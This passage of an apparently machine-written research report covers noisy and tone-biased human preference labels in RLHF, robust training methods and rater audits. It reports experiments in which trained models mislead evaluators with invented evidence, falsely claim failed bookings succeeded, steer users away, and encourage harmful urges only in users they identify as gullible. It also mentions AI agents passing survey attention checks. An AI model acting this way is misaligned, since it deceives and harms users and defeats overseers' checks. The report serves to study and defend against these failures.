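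Correcting for a single flip rate cannot remove directional bias either. When 60 per cent of raters judged by tone, the correct warfarin answer scored 0.08 below the wrong one. Correcting for 20 per cent random flips would widen that gap to 0.13, and any other assumed rate below 50 per cent would also widen it.

Results are mixed even for random noise. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes tests of rDPO and a similar method, cDPO, with up to 30 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF labels flipped at random, the kind of error that both methods assume. As more labels were flipped, performance declined more slowly with these methods than with ordinary DPO, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher rates.

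### A separate flip rate for each comparison

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the same probability formula as Wang's but estimates ε separately for each pair of responses:

1. A small statistical model estimates the chance that the label is wrong from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their scores are.
2. Training uses this estimate to correct the loss. A label with no chance of being wrong counts in full, one with a 50 per cent chance counts for nothing, and one with a higher chance pushes the policy in the opposite direction.
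3. The researchers train the error model first, while the language model has learned broad patterns but not yet memorized individual mistakes. After that, they alternate between the two.

In one test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, skipping the error model's initial training lowered accuracy from 98.6 to 85.0 per cent.

The next table shows accuracy for the 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, with flips that depended on features of the responses.

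| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | rDPO (one flip rate) | FA-DPO (separate flip rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

When 40 per cent of the labels were flipped, correcting for a single flip rate gave lower accuracy than no correction, and lower than guessing. FA-DPO kept nearly all its accuracy. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it reached 78.9 per cent with the same share of labels flipped, against 66.6 per cent for the best alternative.

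The simulation suited FA-DPO, though, because Xu and colleagues generated the flips from the kinds of features it uses, although they made the test harder by giving it only length. Human mistakes may depend on things that none of these features capture, such as whether the rater knows what warfarin is. In the row with no added flips, which is closer to ordinary use, FA-DPO beat the best alternative by 2.3 points in accuracy but did not improve on its win rate.

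FA-DPO also cannot learn that raters wrongly favour one kind of response, which is the error that matters most here. Its features describe the pair as a whole and stay the same when the two responses are swapped. It can learn that raters are often wrong when one response is much longer than the other, but not that they wrongly favour the longer one. Likewise, it would estimate the same chance of error for a mistaken label favouring the confident warfarin answer and a correct label favouring the hedged one. "Instance-dependent" methods like this one don't assume that errors are equally common across all pairs, but they may still assume that errors are equally common in both directions.

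### Leaving out labels that do not fit

Pan and colleagues, whose noise estimates for public datasets appear earlier in this report, use a different approach called SelectiveRM. It is based on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to match one collection of things with another.

A fixed language model first turns every prompt and response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SelectiveRM then calculates a mismatch score between each labelled response and each of the reward model's predictions. The score is low if the labelled response is similar in meaning to the response behind the prediction and the label agrees with the prediction. If a response is labelled "bad" but the reward model predicts that all similar responses are good, its scores are all high. SelectiveRM leaves out the responses that match worst and trains on the rest, repeating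 the process as the predictions change. The share left out equals the estimated share of wrong labels. For HH-RLHF, that would mean discarding 39 per cent of the data.

The researchers flipped labels in three datasets and measured the mean squared error of predictions on clean test data. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced the error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. The error also fell by 24 to 30 per cent with language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, but these models only supplied numerical descriptions to a small network, which was the only part that learned from the labels. This result is therefore weak evidence about how a large reward model would behave if all of it were trained on noisy labels.

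Policies trained with SelectiveRM's scores were slightly safer. On three tests of resistance to harmful requests, judged by another AI model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. Scores for a Llama 2 model of the same size rose by between 0.012 and 0.036.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones, and may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern. Raters who judge by tone could easily produce such a pattern. If most confident answers about drugs have favourable labels, the pharmacist's objection to one of them does not fit the pattern, and SelectiveRM would tend to leave it out.

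*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies a similar gap in defences against sabotage. Earlier methods for training on a fixed dataset dealt with random noise, so the paper proposes one for a limited number of label flips chosen by an attacker. Raters who trust a confident tone also make errors that push towards a particular result, though not deliberately. To correct those errors, a developer needs at least some judgements from people who know the answer.

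## Training experiments that reward human approval

The label-flip experiments compared reward models with the labels people originally gave, so they can't show what happens when people sincerely approve of wrong answers and a model then learns to win that approval. Testing this requires tasks with known right answers, so that researchers can count separately how often the model is right and how often people believe it.

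### Stories and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered questions about stories averaging 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The model had to choose between two possible answers to each question and argue for its choice. In the second, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

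The researchers trained the story model twice, once with each of two reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the "general" one on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the second task, programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate a hurried human check, since people in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The test results correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

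People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and could consult the story as they did so. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote.

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
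|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the models got hardly any more answers right.

Pressure to agree probably doesn't explain the result, because raters earned more for correct verdicts, and Wen and colleagues had already dropped ten of their 45 Upwork recruits for low accuracy, particularly those who agreed blindly with the model. They also dropped half of the 20 students they first hired, for cheating or carelessness. Laziness doesn't explain the result either, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Nine of the ten remaining students made more mistakes on those programs, though with so few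 people the increase was only just statistically significant.

The 58.5 per cent in the first row is worse than guessing, so the trained model's arguments probably led evaluators towards the wrong answer.

The evaluators' written comments suggest what training changed. The story model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training some of it was nonsense, or the argument switched sides halfway through. After training, the invented evidence was relevant and the arguments were consistent. One evaluator, shown made-up statistics, wrote "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model's programs were harder to follow, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests but failed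 the first test a student wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests but passed every test the student wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward given only for correct answers. People's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less with this reward, which suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the larger rise.

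### A reward model that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in 2026 through the machine-learning conference ICLR. They reran the original code, intending to build on the work, and reproduced the training pattern for the general reward, but their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

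They traced this to two features of the code. First, the program cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the model in training. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and classified 86 to 88 per cent of examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. Second, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story.

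A model in that position can only guess and then defend its guess. A reward model without the story can only reward a defence that sounds good, much as a rater who has never heard of warfarin goes by tone. A table in the original paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model was given part of it.

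The critics then fixed the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. By their account, it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent in the original experiment.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws were part of the design. According to Chandna and colleagues' summary of the reply, realistic human evaluation involves shortened texts and limited information. Wen added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics answer that those judges had other sources of information, and that a developer who found these features in a real training run would treat them as bugs.

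Real raters do judge answers about documents they have not read, and the Gemini rule against skipping specialist prompts made this almost certain. A reward model that cannot see the story is a crude but fair imitation of a rater in that position. Hiding most of the story from the model being trained is much harder to defend, because then even a perfect rater could not have taught it to answer correctly. A developer whose raters lacked the relevant knowledge would still normally let the model read the whole question.

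### What is left of the result

The critics repaired one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study in any. Each training run took eight high-end processors about three days, and their budget was tight. They see no reason why the task-specific reward would avoid the same problems, since its reward model was also trained without the story, but they did not test this.

Chandna and colleagues' fix added the full story but also changed the model and prompts. To separate these effects, they kept the new model and prompts and removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story matters a great deal for getting answers right. But what they call reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, disappeared even without the story. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. Some of it must have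 come from the older model or prompts.

Reward hacking in that sense is also a poor test of the original claim. A model that is guessing between two options can't get much less accurate, and the original fall in accuracy was only about two points. A model could stay at 50 per cent accuracy and still become far more convincing, which is what the human evaluators found.

The repaired model might also be more convincing when it is wrong, but nobody has shown its wrong answers to people. Suppose people accepted 70.2 per cent of them, as they did with the original general reward. Since 28 per cent of the model's answers are wrong, about 20 per cent of all its answers would be both wrong and believed. Before training, that share was about 24 per cent, based on the original acceptance rate of 46.7 per cent for wrong answers. Even in this bad case, training would leave users with fewer false beliefs,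 though they would find it harder to tell which answers to doubt.

The programming result withstands criticism better. The critics found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training and that a limit on program length may have favoured dense, unreadable code. That could explain some of the tangled logic, but they did not test it. The bigger weakness is that no human judgement went into the programming reward. The experiment shows that a model trained to pass two easy tests also gets its code past people who write a few easy tests. It seems plausible that real raters' habits would teach the same thing, but the experiment did not test this.

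Nobody disputes that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect of this size does not hold, at least for the stories.

### Missing facts and persuasion

People went wrong for different reasons in the two tasks. In the story task, the reward model lacked the facts, and in practice the evaluators lacked most of them too, because they had only three minutes with a story that would take perhaps fifteen to read. The students had what they needed to find the error, since they had the whole program, could run it, and knew how to test it. They stopped looking because the program had passed the checks they thought of.

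The remedies also differ. A judge who lacks the story needs to be given it, but more information would do little for the students, who needed harder tests or a reason to distrust a program that had passed the easy ones.

Both kinds of failure appear in experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, they rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones.

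In the booking setting, a user asks the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. A chatbot that admits the error tends to get a bad rating. After training, the chatbot claimed that the booking had gone through, carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. These users would have objected if they had known about the error.

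In the therapy setting, users describe a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and reward a chatbot that supports it. They can see everything the chatbot does and they like the encouragement, so telling them more about its behavior would not change the rating. After training, the chatbot encouraged users to act on the urge and advised them on how to do it.

Because real users would not all respond this way, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2 per cent of users giving this kind of approval, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent and to behave properly with everyone else, using hints in the users' descriptions of themselves to tell them apart. It still did so when those descriptions no longer said that the users were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely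 detected the change, which is unsurprising if the behaviour appears only with a few people.

This finding applies more to product users than to paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its response, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. Raters who write their own prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are an exception, because their messages may reveal something about them.

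### Filtering out the bad approvals

Williams and colleagues tried to remove such ratings before training by having GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often helped, but less than they expected.

In the therapy setting, the filter could recognize the harm because it was there in the text. It removed a large share of the conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was worse at catching. Users would probably have discovered the false claims when they got to the airport, but they might never find out why the chatbot had discouraged them from booking.

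Adding safety data helped less. Even when comparisons from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF made up 75 per cent of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell. Scores on the standard safety tests still improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was getting better.

### How much the simulated users can tell us

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers set them up to give the kind of approval the researchers were worried about, so the results don't measure how common such approval is. They show that a model that starts out well behaved will learn through ordinary training to find and exploit such approval within a few rounds, if it exists. The same thing happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

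Simulated users may also differ from people in unintended ways. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations and found that chatbots were more sycophantic than human users, and simulated users were more sycophantic still. Simulated conversations may also grow less like human ones as they go on, according to the paper, but this is a smaller concern here because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

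Williams and colleagues cited the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in similar ways. The re-examination weakened that support. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the simulated-user experiments, and one with real users would be hard to justify in the therapy setting.

Companies have evidence from real users, including OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes another production chatbot, whose team trained a model to predict when users would click thumbs-up. This predictor worked well as a measure of quality in a small study, where it ranked chatbot versions much as the team's ordinary reward model did, but the team decided it was unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to give flattery high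 scores. Users also seldom clicked thumbs-up for a clarifying question, even a useful one, and waited for the final answer instead, so the predictor scored long answers above questions about what the user meant.

These users clicked on the last message because they were pleased with the whole conversation. They had not misunderstood anything, and nobody had pushed them to click. The team now uses the predictor only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses.

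*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta combined three training signals from the start: the heart-shaped "Love Reactions" that people can give Meta AI's messages, a helpfulness reward from expert raters, and a separate safety reward. Only about one message in a thousand gets a Love Reaction, so the roughly 100,000 loved examples in the million-example training set represent something like 100 million messages. The people who react may be quite unlike other users, and a model trained on their reactions learns what pleases them.

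### Rating the advice after living with it

If raters lack facts when they approve an answer, a developer could wait to collect ratings until the raters have those facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advises shoppers. Only the chatbot can see a table of features and prices for three products.

Suppose the shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest chatbot says so and the shopper buys nothing, which the researchers score as 0. A dishonest one says that option A has 8K, so the shopper buys the wrong television, which scores −1. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, with less for overpaying. The shopper is happier with the dishonest chatbot at the end of the conversation, but would be happier with the honest one after the television arrives.

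In the paper's terms, an immediate rating depends on the shopper's forecast of the outcome, which the chatbot can influence by what it says. The chatbot can get a better rating by improving the outcome or by raising the shopper's hopes. If the shopper rates the advice after seeing the outcome, raising hopes no longer improves the rating.

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes of purchases because waiting for real ones is slow and letting people suffer bad ones is hard to justify. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the shopper and what happened after the purchase, then gave the rating. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the shopper's true score fell below zero, meaning shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. When it was trained on ratings given after the simulated outcome, both measures rose. This training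 worked even when the rater was shown only part of what had happened. Similar patterns appeared with advice on restaurants and online courses.

The simulated outcomes should not depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so that the chatbot gains nothing by making things sound better than they are. They don't need to be perfectly accurate.

Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, who made better choices and were more satisfied with the chatbot trained on hindsight. This result makes their work the more encouraging of the two lines of research on user feedback, though it too seems to lack an independent replication. The setting suits the method unusually well, because a buyer quickly finds out whether a television has 8K.

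The warfarin question is much less suitable. Most people who take one ibuprofen tablet with warfarin will not have a serious bleed. If one in a hundred did, the other ninety-nine would remember the confident "Yes" as good advice that cured their headache. Collecting their ratings a week later would make the wrong answer look better supported than before. A simulation could avoid this by telling raters the risk instead of a single outcome, but somebody would have to know the risk, and a pharmacist with that knowledge could have judged the original answer directly.

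Hindsight also works by supplying missing facts, which were all the shoppers lacked. It might help users in the therapy setting if they came to regret what the chatbot had encouraged, but Liang and colleagues did not test people who already knew the likely consequences and wanted encouragement anyway. Users who want a chatbot to agree with their politics may never see an outcome that changes their rating. In another setting that Williams and colleagues built, the model learned to agree strongly with such users, however extreme their views.

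## Comprehension checks and rater audits

If developers cannot wait to see the results of following an answer, they have to test raters' understanding while the raters work. Many of the usual quality checks come from survey research, where the main worry is carelessness. A careful rater who knows nothing about warfarin can pass most of these checks and still choose the wrong answer about the drug.

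### Attention checks

An attention check asks raters to do something that anyone reading the screen can do, such as choosing "disagree" for a particular item. It takes a few seconds, can be written by a non-expert, and catches people who click without reading. But the crowd raters in Hosking's study would have passed one and still missed most of the factual errors in confident responses. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistent ratings persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

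Passing an attention check no longer proves that a person did the reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, described an AI system that answers surveys. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, reported that this system passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks. In their own test survey, they found that even small open models passed the checks.

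Researchers disagree about how often chatbots answer real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat and treats separate risks as one. One of them works for the recruitment site Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study, co-written by Prolific employees, that found little sign of chatbots so far.

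The rate of suspected AI use among survey participants may depend on where they are recruited. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to using AI, but could not confirm who had used it. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that supplied most of Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. About 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

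Checking that a human is present can still be quick. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) reports that 181 of 182 people passed a visual test, taking 10.7 seconds on average. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi and others in which 98 per cent of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17 per cent of AI agents. These checks can stop an unattended AI agent, but not a rater who passes one and then asks a chatbot which answer about warfarin is better.

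A rater may also be human but barely able to read the responses. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes a researcher who found that respondents who looked like bots were people abroad who knew little English. A developer would need to test what such raters can judge, because checking that a person is present would not detect the problem.

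### Gold items

A gold item is a task with a known correct answer, mixed in with ordinary tasks. Suppose a developer gives each rater ten gold items with two choices each and requires eight correct answers. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time passes 93 per cent of the time, and a guesser passes 5.5 per cent of the time. If one rater in five guesses, guessers make up about 1.5 per cent of those who pass. The developer pays each rater for ten judgements that produce no new labels, loses 7 per cent of the good raters, and needs someone who knows the answers to do some of the work.

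This check works much less well against raters who go by tone. Developers may prefer gold items with undisputed answers, and on those the right answer is often also the confident one. If the confident answer is right on all ten gold items, a rater who always picks it gets a perfect score. The tone-following raters in the earlier calculations, who picked the confident answer 80 per cent of the time, would pass 68 per cent of the time. If one rater in five were like them, they would make up about 15 per cent of those who passed.

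Gold items can catch raters who favour confident responses if the hedged answer is correct on half of them. A rater who always picks the confident response then gets five of ten right and fails, and one who picks it 80 per cent of the time passes only about 2 per cent of the time. Test designers can balance the items in the same way for length and for agreement with the user.

Gold items need an objectively correct answer. On a question of taste, the "correct" answer is just the developer's preference, so screening raters by it removes people whose values differ from the developer's.

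### Questions about the content

A comprehension check is a question about the content the rater is judging. For example, after a rater compares the two warfarin responses, the check might be "What does the hedged response warn about?" This tests reading but not knowledge, because someone who has never heard of warfarin can find "bleeding" in the text. "What does warfarin do?" tests knowledge, although a rater can look up the answer or paste the question into a chatbot. Either question should appear after the software has saved the rater's choice, because a question about the bleeding warning would show the rater what to look for.

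A planted error is probably a better test. The developer changes one fact in a correct response and keeps the length and tone the same. For example, one version says ibuprofen "can raise your risk of bleeding" and the other says it can lower it. A rater who judges by tone has to guess. Someone qualified has to write each pair, which makes this one of the more expensive checks. The pass mark should also be set carefully, because even the experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors. A developer could set it by giving the same items to people already known to be competent.

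Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. Of the people they suspected of using AI, 67.4 per cent answered correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent of the others. The lower rate surprised them, because current chatbots all answered the question correctly. They suspect that people who used AI for the written questions clicked through the multiple-choice ones themselves, and conclude that comprehension checks remain effective.

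The paper's evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the suspected AI users and the other raters came mostly from different sites. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. The gap in comprehension may therefore reflect a difference between the sites. A rater who pasted the question into a chatbot would also have passed the comprehension check.

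### Repeated, reworded and reordered items

Repeating an item takes as much rater time as a gold item, but the developer doesn't need to know the correct answer. When a two-choice item is repeated, a rater who guesses changes their answer half the time, while one who is right 90 per cent of the time on each occasion changes it 18 per cent of the time. If a developer repeats ten items and allows up to three changed answers, 91 per cent of the accurate raters pass, but so do 17 per cent of the guessers.

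The next table compares this with the two sets of gold items. It gives the chance that each kind of rater passes.

| Rater | Gold items, right answer always confident | Gold items, right answer confident on half | Repeated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Guesses | 5.5% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Picks the confident answer 80% of the time | 68% | 2% | 60% |
| Always picks the confident answer | 100% | 0% | 100% |

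These figures are calculated as if every answer were independent. Raters may remember an item or make the same mistake twice, and either would make them look more consistent.

Rewording an item while keeping its meaning detects judgements that depend on phrasing. In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13 per cent of participants gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content. These checks miss raters who consistently misread the question. To find them, the researchers recommend comparing how different groups answer the same items or interviewing raters about how they understood the question. They suggest repeating and rewording only a small subset of items, since doing so for all of them would be too expensive. How small the subset can be is still an open question.

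Randomizing which response appears on the left takes no extra work, and it stops a habit of choosing the left one from favouring any kind of response. It also exposes the habit, because in 100 comparisons a rater without it has about a 96 per cent chance of choosing the left response between 40 and 60 times, whatever they know about the subject. Asking raters whether position affects their choices would be less reliable. Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position.

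### Timing and written reasons

Labelling software can easily record how long each choice takes. Someone who chooses between two 200-word responses after five seconds has not read them. A slow choice is much harder to interpret. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took about ten minutes on the survey and the others took about six, though the difference was not statistically significant. The students in Wen's programming experiment spent slightly longer on the more misleading programs and made more mistakes. A quick choice can also be an informed one, since a pharmacist may need only a few seconds to see what is wrong with the confident warfarin answer.

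Writing a reason takes a rater longer than making the choice. The reason can reveal a misunderstanding, as when Wu's participant praised the "accurate information" in a response that called Lucifer a planet, but only if someone checks it against both responses. The length of a reason and the time spent on it don't help identify misunderstandings, as Wu's swapping experiment showed.

Written reasons can also show that a rater has been using a chatbot. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that a detector can look at all of a person's answers together and find patterns that no single answer shows, such as how much their length varies. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users wrote answers with a median of 31 words, compared with 12 for other people, and their answers were more alike. These methods would not detect a rater who clicks the chatbot's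 choice and writes nothing.

Preventing AI use may not produce better work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for a group on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 per cent of responses were low quality, including "traffic jam" as an answer to a question about data policy. They estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of this group may still have used AI. On Prolific, they suspected none of the 50 participants who were asked not to use AI, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked. This difference could be due to chance.

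A developer who wants raters to explain their choices should ask for reasons on every choice or on a random sample. Asking only when a rater rejects a suggested label makes disagreeing more work than agreeing.

### "Cannot judge" and expert re-rating

A button marked "cannot judge" lets raters skip questions they know they do not understand. In an earlier example, raters understood 77 per cent of the questions and judged the rest by tone, so 74 per cent of their labels were right. If they recognized half of the questions they did not understand and skipped those, 81 per cent of the remaining labels would be right, and about 12 per cent of the questions would go to experts.

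The other half would stay in the data, because the button doesn't help with raters who feel sure. Its usefulness also depends on pay, since raters who earn nothing for pressing it have a reason to guess, while those who earn the full rate have a reason to press it whenever the responses are long. A developer could check for such unnecessary presses by including some long but easy items.

Expert re-rating finds errors that the rater did not suspect and the software did not flag. The developer draws a random sample of finished labels and has qualified people judge the same comparisons without seeing the original choices. Unlike gold items, re-rating estimates the share of wrong labels on the project's actual comparisons.

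An expert audit can also show whether the errors favour confident responses, if the developer separates comparisons where the expert chose the more confident response from those where the expert chose the hedged one. If 23 per cent of raters judged by tone, as in the earlier calculation, about 12 per cent of labels would be wrong in the first group and 26 per cent in the second. Random flips that had the same effect on the warfarin pair would make 26 per cent wrong in both groups. An expert who re-rated 200 comparisons from each group would find about 24 errors in the first and 52 in the second, a difference too large to be chance. At five minutes each and $50 an hour, those 400 judgements would cost about $1,700.

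Experts can also be wrong, and on some subjects, such as endorsement in emotional support, they often disagree. Having two experts judge each comparison would at least reveal the disagreements. Developers should also ask experts to judge only accuracy, because expertise in a subject such as pharmacy doesn't make someone a better judge of tone.

### An audit for pressure

A rater might pass every one of these checks and still give way when the screen suggests the other answer. To find out how often that happens, a developer has to vary the pressure while keeping everything else the same:

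1. Hide other raters' labels and reviewers' past decisions, so that each rater normally judges alone.
2. Select comparisons with known answers, balanced so that the confident response is right about half the time.
3. Have the software decide at random, for each rater and comparison, whether to show no suggestion, a correct one or a deliberately wrong one.
4. Compare how often raters choose correctly in the three groups.
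5. Keep the affected labels out of the training data, tell the raters afterwards about the planted suggestions, and do not hold mistakes on them against anyone.

Suppose an audit finds that raters are right 74 per cent of the time without a suggestion, 84 per cent with a correct one and 58 per cent with a wrong one. The 26 per cent of labels that are wrong without a suggestion have some other cause, such as raters not understanding the responses. The wrong suggestion accounts for the further 16-point drop in accuracy. To be reasonably sure of detecting a ten-point drop, the audit would need about 330 independent labels in each group, and more if each rater supplied several.

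The box that contains the suggestion might affect raters even when it is empty. Hu and Qu controlled for a similar effect in their study of AI safety reviewers by including simulated peers who declined to comment. On average, the AI reviewers wrongly flagged 36.4 per cent of harmless items when they judged alone, 56.5 per cent when asked again with silent peers, and 87.5 per cent when the peers asserted the wrong label. Without the silent peers, the researchers would have attributed the whole 51-point increase to the wrong label, although 20 points of it appeared when the peers said nothing. An audit of human raters could similarly show some of them a box that reads "no suggestion available".

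A drop in accuracy still doesn't show whether raters changed their minds or only went along with the suggestion. To help tell, the developer could ask them again a week later without the suggestion. Raters who only went along should return to the right answer, while some of those who were persuaded should stay with the wrong one. The developer could also tell some raters that the software picks its suggestions at random. Random suggestions contain no information, so if they still changed these raters' choices, the raters could not have been treating them as evidence.

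The same method can also measure other kinds of pressure. For example, a project could tell a random half of its raters that a reviewer will see their next choice. The method cannot measure pressure that affects everyone equally, such as the fear of losing the job, unless the developer removes that pressure for some raters.

### Auditing for the rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit, not yet carried out, to test their hypothesis that distressing work makes raters favour immediate, unconditional emotional support. The audit would examine what trained models write, because outsiders cannot see the raters or their labels.

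The auditor collects 200 prompts, 50 in each of four groups: trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and messages on the border between needing support and calling for a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features of the answers, such as how early they validate the user's feelings and how much validation they contain compared with practical suggestions. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be concentrated in the answers to distressed users, whereas a model that developers had trained to be warm in general should be warmer in all four groups.

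The researchers make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with the amount of distressing material they have seen, but testing this requires companies' private records. The other four concern differences between models or between kinds of prompt.

Their planned pilot would compare three stages in the training of Tulu 3, an openly released model. They set thresholds in advance, including a minimum agreement of 0.6 between the software's classifications and independent ones, and a minimum size for the difference between models. The pilot can only test whether the measurements work. It could not show that raters' distress caused a difference. GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training.

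A developer could test the hypothesis more directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for labels that drift during a work session, or that shift across many raters at once after the material changes. They say the hypothesis would be weakened if labels stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. A developer could also randomly place the same comparisons near the start or end of a shift. This would not require distressing anyone on purpose, but it would not separate the effects of distress from those of ordinary tiredness.

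### Looking for corruption in the finished data

All of these checks require access to raters. Wu used the reward models trained on deliberately swapped labels to examine whether statistical tests can find corrupted labels when the raters are no longer available.

One of these methods, McNemar's test, compares two reward models on the same pairs of responses. It counts only the pairs where exactly one model matches the human choice. If the models are equally good, each should be right on about half of these. When Wu swapped 10 per cent of the labels, DeBERTa lost a little accuracy. Among the pairs where only one model was right, the model trained on the original labels was right on about 522 and the other on about 445. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 75 tries.

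In Wu's trials, this test detected 10 per cent corruption 64 per cent of the time and 20 per cent corruption every time. A different test, which used five trained models, detected every level of corruption.

Developers seldom have the several trained models or the clean reference that such tests need. A developer with a single set of doubtful labels can train a reward model on them and check whether its margins are small, but small margins may also mean that the responses were hard to tell apart. Comparing labels from two vendors would be more practical. A significant difference would show that the two sets are not equally good at predicting the test labels, but not which vendor's raters understood more.

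Wu's "clean" reference was also the original HH-RLHF data, so the tests could not detect errors or biases already in it. A better reference would have to come from people who know the answers, so the developer would still need expert re-rating.

### AI help for raters

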